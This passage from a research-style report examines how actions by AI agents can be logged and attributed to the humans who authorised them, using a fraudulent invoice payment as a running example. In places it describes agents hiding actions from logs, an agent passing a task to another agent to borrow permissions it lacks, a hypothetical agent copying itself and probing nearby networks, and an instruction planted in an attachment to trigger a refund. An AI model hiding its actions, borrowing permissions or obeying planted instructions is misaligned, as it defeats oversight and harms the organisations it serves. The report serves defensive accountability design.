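where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of actions in each log and m is the number in both. If one log has 900 actions, another has 800 and 720 are in both, the estimate is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. The two logs together contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are in neither. The formula assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second.

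Theodoro tested a version of this method by repeatedly shutting down and restarting the software that forwarded two logs. The estimate also used a third source, the state of the systems after the agents had worked on them. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, but in only 10 of them without the third source. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems. If those count as failures, the three-source result no longer clearly meets the 90% target set in advance.

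The method can also fail without warning. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose entries 20% more often for actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only about a fifth of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. An agent or administrator who hides particular actions would cause this kind of selective loss, so the method is better suited to accidental loss than to concealment. Theodoro recommends judging whether to trust the method from the design of the logs, not from the estimate.

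### False entries in a sound log

The entry for the 9,400 euros could pass all of these checks and still be false. The gateway wrote it, nobody changed it, witnesses signed the root, and the bank's statement has a matching payment. But if someone altered the supplier's file before the gateway consulted it, the gateway could have wrongly recorded the supplier's account as verified.

Cryptography cannot correct this, because a hash or signature is computed from an entry's text and works equally well whether the text is true or false. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change it unnoticed. Finding out who holds account 7731 requires asking a party that knows.

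*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that such questions be answered before an agent can act. The proposal is based on how institutions supervise professionals. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for interactions and a valid registration, each confirmed by a different source. The procedure would apply to the invoice as follows.

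1. The agent declares the payment to a central service, the hub. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the confirmations it requires.
2. The agent collects them. The bank that holds account 7731 states who owns it, and the purchasing department's system states whether the goods arrived. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures and rejects any answer that has expired or belongs to another request. It also rejects the request if a confirmation is missing.
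4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the confirmed facts and refuses the payment unless the policy permits it. It records the decision with all the evidence.

In the invoice case, the bank would name an owner other than the supplier, and the hub would refuse the payment. The agent could not forge a different answer because it does not have the bank's signing key. Besides altering the company's file, the fraudster would have to deceive the bank or steal its key.

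How much this adds depends on how independent the sources are. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true. For example, a service that looked up bank details in the company's own supplier file would sign the fraudster's account number. A fact may also change between the check and the payment, although a short expiry time reduces that risk.

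The signed answer also has to identify what the source checked. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software release example, the test system signs the test results and the request identifier, but the signed message does not identify which version was tested. A payment system that copied this format might let an agent have one account checked and then pay another. To prevent that, the bank's answer should include the account number, and the hub should compare it with the number in the order.

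Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but gives no measurements, and expects several outside requests per action to be too much overhead for routine operations. A company that pays thousands of invoices could ask for the bank's confirmation only when somebody changes a supplier's account number. The company would then have to treat that change as a consequential action and record it like a payment. In the invoice case, the fraudster's edit would have triggered the check before any agent could use the new number.

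## Why identifying the agent does not settle who is accountable

Suppose the log in the invoice case is complete, unaltered and true, and its entry for the 9,400 euros contains the second agent's identifier, a label or credential that distinguishes one agent, or one running instance of it, from others. The company then knows for certain which agent sent the money, but not who is accountable for the payment. A better identifier would not help without a record of whose authority the agent was using.

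### The case for agent identifiers

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case for agent identifiers. It proposes one for each agent instance, meaning the model together with the history, tools and memory it has for a particular user.

Identifiers help investigators connect incidents. If an agent divides a harmful task among sub-agents, investigators can link the pieces to the agent that created the sub-agents. If several companies complain about agents, they can find out whether they are dealing with the same one. Existing credentials are less useful for this. An access token belongs to a single service, so investigators cannot use it to connect what an agent did at a bank with what it did at a supplier. Many users can also share one internet address.

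An operator can also use identifiers to stop a faulty agent while leaving the others running. The company in the invoice case could suspend the second agent, list every other payment that agent made and check each account number.

An identifier can also carry certificates, which are signed claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. A certificate is only as reliable as its certifier. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

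Certificates can also go out of date, because agents may acquire tools while they run. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes an agent certified to write and test code that picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials stay valid, although it can now do much more than anyone approved. Zhou therefore proposes a requirement called capability integrity. The certificate covers the agent's model and a hash of its full list of tools, and any change to either invalidates the certificate until a person or organisation authorises the agent again. Before granting access to a credential, a verifier takes four steps:

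1. It checks the signatures from the agent's certificate up to a trusted root.
2. It recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and compares it with the certificate.
3. It checks that the request is within the limits in the certificate.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

In Zhou's basic version, verification takes about 97 microseconds. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so it would stay the same if a vendor altered the code but not the description.

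In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to identify the human operator as well as the agent. They argue that earlier identity systems for agents rely on keys, which do not show who is operating the agent. In their system, the agent checks its owner's biometric data before it will work. A blockchain holds a public record linking the owner to the agent, and a cryptographic proof shows outsiders that the running program is the registered one. Zhou objects that the program can stay the same while the agent acquires new tools. The design also assumes that each agent serves one owner, which would not suit an accounts department.

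Chan and colleagues treat the link to a person as a separate function, which they call identity binding. Someone authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to the agent or its actions. Although they advocate identifiers, they do not claim that an identifier alone leads to a person.

### Why the agent's identity is not enough

An auditor who knows the agent can infer the person only under a strict condition. Write a(x) for the agent that took action x, and p(x) for the person whose decision authorised it. Knowing a(x) is enough to find p(x) only if, for any two actions x and y,

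a(x) = a(y) implies p(x) = p(y)

Identifying an agent settles who is accountable only if the same person is behind everything it does. That may be true of a personal assistant with one user, but it is often false in a company.

Many agents serve several principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. Suppose five clerks share an accounts agent and the finance manager sets its limits. Every payment carries the same identifier, whichever clerk asked for it. If the company ran a separate instance for each clerk, the identifier would point to one clerk but still not to the manager. It may even point to the wrong clerk if the instances share stored state. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) notes that when users share an agent's stored state, material meant for one user can be reapplied to another without any attack. A payment in one clerk's session might then follow an instruction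 from another clerk's session.

Copies cause a different problem. Each copy may serve one person on one task, so the condition could hold, but somebody has to record whom the copy served before it disappears. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI calls because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent that gave a build number had approved the connection, but nobody claims it, and the open-source agents no longer exist. Accurate labels for every agent would give the investigators only a list of programs that had stopped running.

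The identifier is also the same whether or not anybody authorised the act. Zhou bases the certificate on the agent's model and tools and deliberately excludes its conversation, so the certificate is equally valid when the agent pays an invoice at a clerk's request and when it obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's email. Zhou uses a separate ledger of interactions to record that difference. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that lacks a permission can pass the task to one that has it. The receiving agent treats the request as legitimate, so the log contains a genuine identifier and a valid permission for an act that nobody with authority approved. They propose checking authority again at every privileged action, because another agent's output does not prove authorisation.

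Even if an auditor can single out one agent, that agent cannot answer for its actions or be punished, and it has no money of its own to compensate a supplier. Lin and colleagues point out that an AI system has no legal status, and Reid and colleagues write that it is "not sanctionable", so its accountability cannot be equivalent to an employee's. The company can restrict the agent or shut it down, which may prevent further losses but does not make anyone answer for the loss that has already occurred. A record that identifies only the agent therefore does not establish who is accountable.

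### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, call the missing link thin identity. Thin identification ties every action by an AI system to a human principal, much as "know your customer" rules tie bank transactions to identifiable people. It still requires telling agents apart, since otherwise one agent's act might be attributed to another agent's principal. It also has to work even when users would rather not be traced. Even well-meaning users have some reason to prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace, because they risk liability for those actions.

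Their other notion, thick identity, concerns the agents themselves. It means dividing the mass of models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues want this because they think the law should act on AI systems directly. If an employee commits a crime that no manager ordered or could have foreseen, the law can punish the employee as well as, or instead of, the employer. They want the same option for agents, because users cannot watch every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of having one.

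To deter misconduct, punishment must reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues compare agents to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes. Anyone applying the law therefore has to know whether they are dealing with one agent or two, and they cannot tell by counting identifiers.

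Agents cannot be punished under present law, but Arbel and colleagues propose changing it by creating an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. The corporation could hold property, make contracts and lose its assets in a lawsuit, which would give the agents running it a reason to avoid harm. It is uncertain whether agents would respond this way, and nobody has tried the scheme. Even under this proposal, an agent's identifier would not be enough, because the corporation would pay any damages and would need identifiable human owners.

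### How the link to the principal gets lost

Reid and colleagues call it a principal attribution failure when nobody can establish on whose behalf an agent acted. They give three causes, each of which could arise in the invoice case.

| Cause | What the payment log would contain | What the company could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | The clerk's login | Whether the clerk or an agent made the payment |
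| An agent with several users | The shared agent's identifier | Which clerk asked for the payment |
| No link between agents and principals | The second agent's identifier | Whom that agent was working for |

Shared credentials may be the most misleading of these, because the record names a person and so looks complete. NIST warns in *Back to the Future* about agents that run on someone's own computer under that person's account. Such an agent has all of the user's access, so it may do things in the user's name that the user did not fully understand or agree to. This undermines non-repudiation, because a clerk who made a payment can blame the agent, and a clerk who did not make it cannot prove it.

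NIST adds that people often leave long-lived keys in configuration files and logs, where an agent might find and use them. The payment log could then contain the name of a clerk who had never used an agent.

Agent identifiers are necessary in these cases because, without them, the clerk may be blamed for what the agent did. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. If the operator is another system, however, this binding still does not identify a person. Reid and colleagues propose a named owner for every agent identifier, which would at least give the auditor someone to ask.

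NIST expects consumer services to have more difficulty. A company can issue credentials to its own agents, but a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. If the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent.

### Recovering authorship after the logs are lost

Sometimes the agent's identity is missing too, because people copy agents' text into reports and emails without the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives*, by Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), tests implicit execution tracing, a method that hides a signal in the choice of words so that each passage can later be traced to the agent that wrote it.

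1. Each agent has its own secret key, and a registry lists which key belongs to which agent.
2. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one on the basis of the scores. The method shifts the scores slightly in a pattern that depends on the agent's key.
3. An auditor with the registry calculates how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern. For agent a and a window of w tokens starting at position t, the fit is f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), where xⱼ(a) is the score of token j under that agent's key.
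4. Software looks for abrupt changes in how far the best-fitting agent leads the others. It marks these as boundaries and assigns each segment to the agent that fits best.

In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned tokens to the right agent with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867. Two language models that had only the text, not the hidden signal, scored below 0.33. Two older methods of marking text, adapted to the same task, scored 0.744 to 0.842. The new method beat the better of these in every setting, by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points.

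In a second, harder test, the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and used the method to restore them. They then tried three ways of searching the transcripts for the agent responsible for the failure. The table shows how often each one identified the right agent.

| Search method | Names intact, no hidden signal | Names removed, no hidden signal | Names removed, then restored from the signal |
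|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) cites the last column as "agent-level attribution", which a reader could easily take to mean authorship. The column measures how often the search found the agent that caused the failure. An auditor who relied on the result would accuse the wrong agent more than three times out of four. Missing names explain only part of these errors, since the searches were often wrong even with the names intact.

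The method also requires every agent to cooperate by applying its key while writing. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test agents that suppress the signal or forge another agent's signal. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal. The method would probably be of little use for a payment order, because the model has almost no choice of words when writing an amount and an account number.

If a later version assigned every token correctly, the auditor in the invoice case would learn that the first agent wrote the handoff and the second wrote "supplier account verified". The registry would connect those passages to two keys and the keys to two agents. Neither the clerk nor the manager would appear in the result, because the registry lists no people.

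### A registry of owners

One reply is that the registry should list people as well. Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry of algorithmic corporations and their human owners. An agent acting for a corporation would present a signed credential, which the other party could check against the registry in milliseconds. The registry could also include limits, such as a maximum payment, and transactions above the limit would fail. Short-lived copies would act with restricted credentials from the corporation, so their acts could still be traced after the copies were gone. The owner's name could stay private unless investigators needed it.

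A registry of agents and their owners would solve much of this problem for outsiders. Someone injured by an unknown agent could find a company or person to sue, and a business could refuse to deal with agents with no registered owner. The householder's investigators would have had a name to start from.

The registry would help only where people used it, and Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary registration would not be enough. Accident victims do not choose which agent injures them, deceptive agents may present false credentials, some counterparties prefer secrecy, and others would rather not know. They therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check them. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people carries risks, including data leaks and harm to whistleblowers, and conclude that it may not be appropriate for every use.

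Even a complete registry would identify owners rather than the people who made decisions. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to licence plates, but a plate leads to a car's registered owner, who may not have been driving. In the invoice case, the registered owner would be the company, which everyone already knew. If the company had listed its head of IT as the owner of both agents, the auditor would reach someone who had made no decisions about payments. Chan and colleagues accept that the linked party may not be fully responsible, and suggest that an employee, the managers who review the agent's work and the company might share responsibility.

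In Arbel and colleagues' design, an AI manager would hold the corporation's master key, and the law would treat anything done with the corporation's credentials as the corporation's own act. An auditor could trace a payment through each restricted credential to the AI manager and then look up the human owner. Even that complete trail might not contain any human decision about the payment.

### Strict liability for the deployer

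Another objection is that nobody needs to find the individual if the deployer always pays. Under strict liability, a party must compensate for harm it causes even if it was not at fault. A customer who lost money through a company's agent would not have to prove which employee gave the agent which instruction.

This is largely right for compensation. The victim wants the money back, and a company that has to pay has a reason to improve its agents and its records. Strict liability also makes it less tempting to blame a junior employee whose login appears in the log.

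The victim must still show whose agent caused the harm, which can be difficult when several companies' agents interact. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes failures that spread from one compromised agent through a network of well-behaved ones and leave no proximate cause (one close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability). Each principal may control and see only part of what happened. Some harms are visible only in statistics for a whole population, so no single victim has a case. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to prove causation.

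A deployer may also be bankrupt or in another country. Arbel and colleagues add that liability does not deter harm that the human principal could not practicably have prevented. This is slightly overstated, because a company facing strict liability could still use agents for fewer tasks. But the threat of paying damages may not change how the agents behave on the tasks the company still gives them.

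In the invoice case, strict liability would settle very little. The company has already lost the 9,400 euros and presumably still owes the supplier, so the loss falls on the deployer anyway. It needs to know whether the manager's approval covered a changed account number, whether the clerk was entitled to request the payment, and who had access to the supplier's file. The answers affect whether it should rewrite the manager's instructions, restrict access to the file or discipline someone, and perhaps whether its insurer will pay. To answer these questions, the company needs evidence of what the manager authorised and how that authority reached the second agent.

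## What it takes to attribute an action to a human decision authority

To find out what the manager authorised, the company in the invoice case needs evidence of a decision as well as evidence of a payment. For a signal to be attributable to a decision authority, the record must establish:

- which person or office decided;
- what they decided, when, and within what limits;
- why they were entitled to decide it;
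- how this action followed from that decision, with no missing step.

Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. A sales director may sign a clear grant of payment powers, though only the finance manager has the authority to give them. Or the finance manager's grant may be valid, but the log doesn't show whether the agent acted under that grant or another.

Part of the test can go into a formula. Let E be the actions the person was entitled to authorise, D the actions the decision covered, and A the actions that the handoffs left open to the agent. An action x passes if

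x ∈ E ∩ D ∩ A

Passing the check shows that the action was permissible, but not that it resulted from the decision. A payment that a fraudster induced could pass, so the record also needs to link the action to the decision.

Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, trace authority to roles, contracts, legal instruments and legally recognised relationships. An automated system has no authority of its own. A credential represents authority that somebody delegated, but it often omits the conditions and purposes attached to that authority. A valid credential therefore shows what an agent was able to do, not whether it was entitled to do it. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, similarly warns that a session identifier does not prove delegated authority, and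 that a receipt from a transparency log does not prove that anyone authorised the action.

### The people behind one payment

Suppose the company bought both agents from a software firm, listed its head of IT as their owner, and requires a supervisor to approve payments above the manager's limit. Six parties then have some connection to the 9,400 euros.

| Role | Who | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
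| User | The clerk | To have the week's invoices paid |
| Registered owner | The head of IT | To keep the agents running |
| Approver | The supervisor | Nothing, because the payment was below the limit |
| Developer | The software firm | How the agents work in general |
| Deployer | The company | To use agents in its accounts department |
| Decision authority | The finance manager | That the accounts agent may pay verified suppliers up to 10,000 euros per invoice |

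In a small business, one person may hold several of these roles, and a log that mixes them up does little harm.

An approver can also be the decision authority. If company rules entitle a supervisor to approve a 15,000-euro invoice, the supervisor's approval is the authorising decision. If someone without that right clicks to approve it, the click is evidence only that they responded to a prompt, whether or not they paid attention.

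With invented dates and limits, a full record of the payment might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 9,400 euros to the account ending 7731 | Gateway record, bank statement |
| Decision authority | Finance manager, and the name of the person who held the post on 2 March | Staff register |
| Decision | The accounts agent may pay invoices from verified suppliers | Signed grant |
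| Scope | Up to 10,000 euros per invoice; nothing about changed account numbers | Text of the grant |
| Time | Granted on 2 March, valid until 31 December, in force at the time of payment | Grant, list of withdrawn grants |
| Entitlement | Board policy lets the finance manager authorise payments up to 50,000 euros | Policy in force on 2 March |
| Link | Grant, clerk's request, first agent, second agent, gateway, bank | Handoff records with a shared operation id |
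| Unresolved | Whether "verified" covered the new account number | None |

This record identifies the manager, but it does not establish that the manager authorised a payment to account 7731. Bucci and Lu observe that a human delegate might have asked about such an ambiguity, whereas software acts as far as its rules permit. The company still has to interpret the grant, but it can at least work from the original wording instead of people's recollections.

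### Tokens that identify the user and the agent

Many websites use the OAuth 2.0 standard to let an application act on someone's account without learning the password. The application receives an access token and sends it with each request. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards, warns that agents that use OAuth unchanged often replay their users' tokens, which destroys accountability as any shared credential does.

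Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, calls this impersonation and distinguishes it from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and openly represents the user. Delegation works as follows:

1. The agent sends an authorisation server its own credential and the user's token.
2. The server checks both and applies its policy on who may act for whom.
3. It issues a new token with the user in one field, "sub" (subject), and the agent in another, "act" (actor).
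4. The service that receives the token can check both identities and log them separately.

If the first agent passes the task to a second, the new token can list the second agent as the current actor, with the first agent nested inside. In the invoice case, the bank or the gateway would then have one token identifying the clerk and both agents, so it could distinguish an agent's payment from the clerk's own.

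However, the token identifies the clerk as the subject and does not mention the manager, so the company would have to add a reference to the manager's grant. Jones specifies that the earlier actors in the nested history are informational only and that services must not use them in access decisions. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating this history across several exchanges, and propose such rules. An exchange also does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so the second agent's token may keep working after the company withdraws the clerk's token.

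In an exchange, the server issues the evidence of delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user sign it instead. The design uses three tokens. An identity provider issues the first, which describes the user, as in an ordinary login. The second describes the agent and may include its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and specifies the agent's scope, an expiry time or a way to revoke the grant. A service accepts the agent only after checking all three. If the manager signed such a token, the company would have evidence of the manager's own decision, not just of a server's response to it.

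The usefulness of a signature depends on the text it covers. An instruction such as "Pay verified suppliers" is hard to enforce, and South and colleagues do not consider natural-language instructions reliable enough to use alone. They suggest having a language model translate the instruction into structured rules, which the person reviews and corrects before they take effect. For example, the model might propose "pay only account numbers that somebody has confirmed since their last change", and the manager would have to accept or reject that interpretation. South and colleagues leave testing how reliable the translation is to future work. They also recommend basing the rules on resources, such as accounts and databases, because these are easier to list than tasks.

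Attribution is harder in large companies, where one request may pass through dozens of internal services before anything happens. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) specifies a token that carries the identities of the user and the software, along with the authorisation context, through the whole chain of calls. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a field for the agent. These tokens work within a single trusted domain, such as one company's systems.

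### Authority that can only shrink

An agent's own credential often allows more than its current task requires. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, therefore asks what a delegated task should carry: the authority of the agent that delegates, that of the agent that receives, or neither. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, an architecture for enforcing rules on agents while they run, answers with the intersection. An agent k steps down the chain may do only what everyone before it, and the agent itself, may do:

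authₖ = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

Suppose the manager allows payments of up to 10,000 euros to verified suppliers, the first agent handles only European suppliers, and the second agent's credential permits payments of up to 50,000 euros to anyone. Under the rule, the second agent can pay verified European suppliers up to 10,000 euros. Adding a third agent could only reduce that authority or leave it unchanged, and the workflow stops if no authority remains.

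The rule works only if the tool enforces the chain's limits on authority. A payment tool that checks only the second agent's credential would accept an order for 50,000 euros. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, also forbids anyone to delegate more authority than they hold. It requires systems to validate the whole chain and recommends time limits.

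For each action, Besanson requires an attribution record with six parts:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C⟩

P is the chain of people and agents, starting with the originating principal. The planner is the agent that selected the action, and the executor is the agent that called the tool. The record also includes the tool, the authority remaining at execution, and the rules the system evaluated, with their results. In the invoice case, the first agent is the planner, the second is the executor, and C contains the checks on the amount and the supplier.

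Besanson keeps these records in a tree that branches as the work does, and forbids replacing a sub-agent's record with a summary. Otherwise, in a long chain of delegation, every action could be attributable to some agent but impossible to trace back to the person who started the work. Besanson calls this attribution dilution.

If the software starts the chain P with the clerk, the manager is missing, just as in a token exchange. The calculation of permissions may also fail, because the clerk's right to request payments and the manager's right to authorise them have an empty intersection. The company would need to express the clerk's right as permission to start payments under the manager's grant. Besanson's record has no separate field for the date of the manager's decision or the reason the manager was entitled to make it, so the company would have to add both. The evaluation of SARC, a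 simulated procurement task, is evidence that the design can block forbidden actions, not that an auditor could find the right person.

### A model of eight handoffs

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a simple probability model to estimate how much it helps to shrink authority. A task passes through k handoffs. At each handoff, the request has a probability ε of exceeding what the delegating party may grant, because of a planted instruction, a misread goal or a developer's shortcut.

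Under ambient authority, agents can use any power available to them, so any such expansion reaches the final action. The chance of an action outside the original authority is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If each handoff blocks an excessive request with probability d, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − ε(1 − d))ᵏ. A check at the tool call that catches a share q of the remaining excessive requests multiplies this chance by 1 − q.

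The table uses the book's parameters, ε = 8%, d = 95% and q = 90%.

| Control | One handoff | Three handoffs | Eight handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 8.0% | 22.1% | 48.7% |
| Authority shrinks at each handoff | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.16% |
| Shrinking authority and a check at the tool call | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.32% |

These figures come from a model with parameters the book describes as illustrative, not from measurements of real agents. A simulation of 20,000 tasks per chain length reproduced the results to within 0.41 percentage points, which confirms the algebra but not the assumptions. The model treats handoffs as independent, although one attacker who controls the input could affect them all. It also assumes that an excessive request is equally likely to be refused at every handoff, whereas handoffs between agents are often less well controlled than the one from a person to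 the first agent.

Neither control affects drift, in which agents gradually reinterpret the task without asking for more power. In the model, drift affects 34% of eight-handoff tasks under all three arrangements. With both controls in place, it is about a hundred times as common as an action outside the original authority. Shorter chains reduce both problems. An auditor who finds that an agent stayed within its powers still has to check whether it did what somebody wanted.

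The invoice payment would pass both controls, because nobody asked for a wider right.

### Signed mandates and signed decisions

A mandate is a recorded grant of authority that states what an agent may do, within what limits and until when. The manager's email becomes a mandate once the company records it in that form. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the idea to purchases. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) reports that AP2 records can show the limits a user approved and the information each participant received. The protocol does not specify who bears a loss, how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

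When an action needs a fresh human decision, the agent should not be the one to report that a person agreed. *AI Identity* describes a procedure in which the agent asks the identity provider for permission, and the provider sends a prompt to a device the user has registered. The provider issues a token to the agent only after the user approves the request on that device. This prevents the agent from inventing the approval, though it could still describe the request misleadingly.

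Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, combines the request and the answer in one signed record, the Accountability Proof Block. It is for agents that have halted because the software monitoring them detects a lasting problem, and that only a person may restart. The block has three parts:

- system evidence, which includes the time, the cause of the halt, a unique event identifier and a hash of what the agent did beforehand;
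- the human decision, with the person's identity, the choice to resume, refuse or recalibrate, the reason and the scope;
- a signature over both, made with the person's private key.

Because the signature covers both parts, the person cannot later claim to have approved something else, and nobody can attach the approval to different evidence. The software cannot produce the signature without the key. A company could use the same format for payments outside the manager's mandate, with the account number and the bank's answer as evidence.

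A verifier checks that the signature is valid, that the person is in the register and had not lost that status, that the block is recent, and that its event identifier has not been used before. In Fernandez's tests, it rejected all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or replay a block. Without the identifier check, a verifier accepted one valid block all 1,000 times Fernandez submitted it within the permitted period, so one approval could have released 1,000 payments.

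The block establishes who signed but not whether they were entitled to decide. Fernandez leaves that to a separate access-control system, which could, for example, limit each role to certain kinds of decision. If someone steals the manager's key, the block will attribute the thief's decisions to the manager. The same can happen when software holds the key. In one of Fernandez's experiments, a threshold rule in the program supplied all 1,800 "human" decisions, and every one was to resume. That was a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but it also shows that a valid signature doesn't prove a person made the decision.

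### Three accurate records that do not connect

Attribution is harder when the records belong to different companies. Luitel imagines a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the customer disputes the charge.

The retailer's record shows an order through the customer's account, the payment service's record shows the charge, and the agent provider's record contains the instruction not to buy. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The customer may have given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, through a token that still permits purchases. The retailer therefore receives a valid token but not the instruction, which stays with the agent provider.

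Luitel proposes to connect the records as follows:

1. The provider turns the request into rules, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the customer approves them.
2. It signs a record that binds the customer's account, the agent and the task to those rules.
3. A random task reference travels with every request, and each company stores it.
4. At checkout, the retailer checks the purchase against the signed rules. Here it would refuse the order.
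5. Each company keeps a tamper-evident record of its part, and the customer gets a plain-language receipt.

The reference only lets an investigator match the records, much as the operation id does inside the company in the invoice case. The authority to act comes from the signed rules. Because the provider signs them, a customer who suspects the provider of changing the rules has little protection unless they kept a copy. South and colleagues' design, in which the user signs, would provide stronger evidence against the provider.

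The plan also depends on retailers adopting it, and so far they have little obligation to. A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act of July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records in real time, but Luitel notes that it does not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across companies. On the technical side, *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) addresses how to pass the initiating principal's identity and authorisation to a partner company without exposing internal credentials.

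The company in the invoice case would face the same difficulty as the shirt buyer if it hired an outside firm's agent to pay its suppliers. The firm would have the instructions it received, the bank would have the payment order, and the manager's mandate would be in a file that neither had seen.

### What an honest record contains in hard cases

Many forms have a compulsory field for the person who authorised an action. If no such person exists, software will probably fill the field with the user or the registered owner, and the record will wrongly attribute the decision to them. To keep the record accurate, the field needs to allow the entry "no authorising decision found".

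| Case | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| A mandate given months ago | The mandate, its author and date, evidence that it was still in force, and a note that nobody decided on this action individually |
| A committee decision | The committee, its voting rule, the text of the decision and the members who signed |
| An instruction planted by an outsider | Where the instruction came from, which mandate the agent used, and "no authorising decision found" for the instruction |
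| An action beyond the mandate | The mandate, the limit the agent exceeded, and "no authorising decision found" |
| An action nobody decided on | "No authorising decision found", a list of the records searched, and the deployer and owner under their own titles |

**Old mandates.** Bu distinguishes a standing grant, which covers a class of future actions, from authorisation for a single action. A standing grant is a real decision, so the manager who gave a mandate in March is still the decision authority for a payment made under it in October. But the record has to establish that the mandate was still valid at the time of payment. Proof that a message is new, not a copy, does not establish this, because an agent can send a new request under a withdrawn mandate.

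Withdrawal also takes time to reach every system. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments a minute with a token that lasts 15 minutes, and services do not check for withdrawals in between. It could make up to 300 payments after the manager cancels the mandate. Tallam cites work by Parakhin that limits how many times a token can be used, so a ten-use token would allow at most ten more payments, however fast the agent works. Bucci and Lu point out that a withdrawal and a payment can always coincide, so companies should decide in advance whether actions already under way may finish and how to record them.

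If the manager has since left the company, the record should list the person who held the post in March. Whether the mandate remains valid after that person leaves depends on the company's rules, but the question is less pressing if the mandate has an expiry date.

**Committees.** When several people share authority, the company has to specify how their decisions combine. Besanson requires everyone relevant to agree by default, and any exception that lets one person suffice must be declared in advance. Without this rule, an agent might proceed on the first approval it receives. Many committees decide by majority instead. Fernandez's block can require a minimum number of signatures from different members on the same text, such as three out of five. In tests with a threshold of two, the verifier rejected 1,000 attempts to count one member twice and another 1,000 with a forged second signature.

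The committee is then the decision authority, even if the chair's assistant typed the instruction. If only two of the five signed, the committee made no decision, and the record should not attribute the action to those two as though they had the power to decide alone. The record should also distinguish members who voted against from those who were absent, because someone may later want to know who objected.

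**Planted instructions.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a public complaints system in which an attachment contains an instruction to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent summarises the file and passes the instruction on. The next agent receives it as if it were part of the official's request and asks for refund powers on behalf of a third agent.

In the book's design, every handoff entry records the rights requested, the rights granted and the source of the instruction. For the refund, the entry shows a request for refund powers, a grant without them, and "retrieved content" as the source. The refund is impossible because no agent in the chain held that right. The source label has to stay attached through each summary. According to the book, two common protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting them to each other, do not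 carry the label, so deployers have to add it themselves.

Agents cannot reliably recognise such instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, although the rate was falling.

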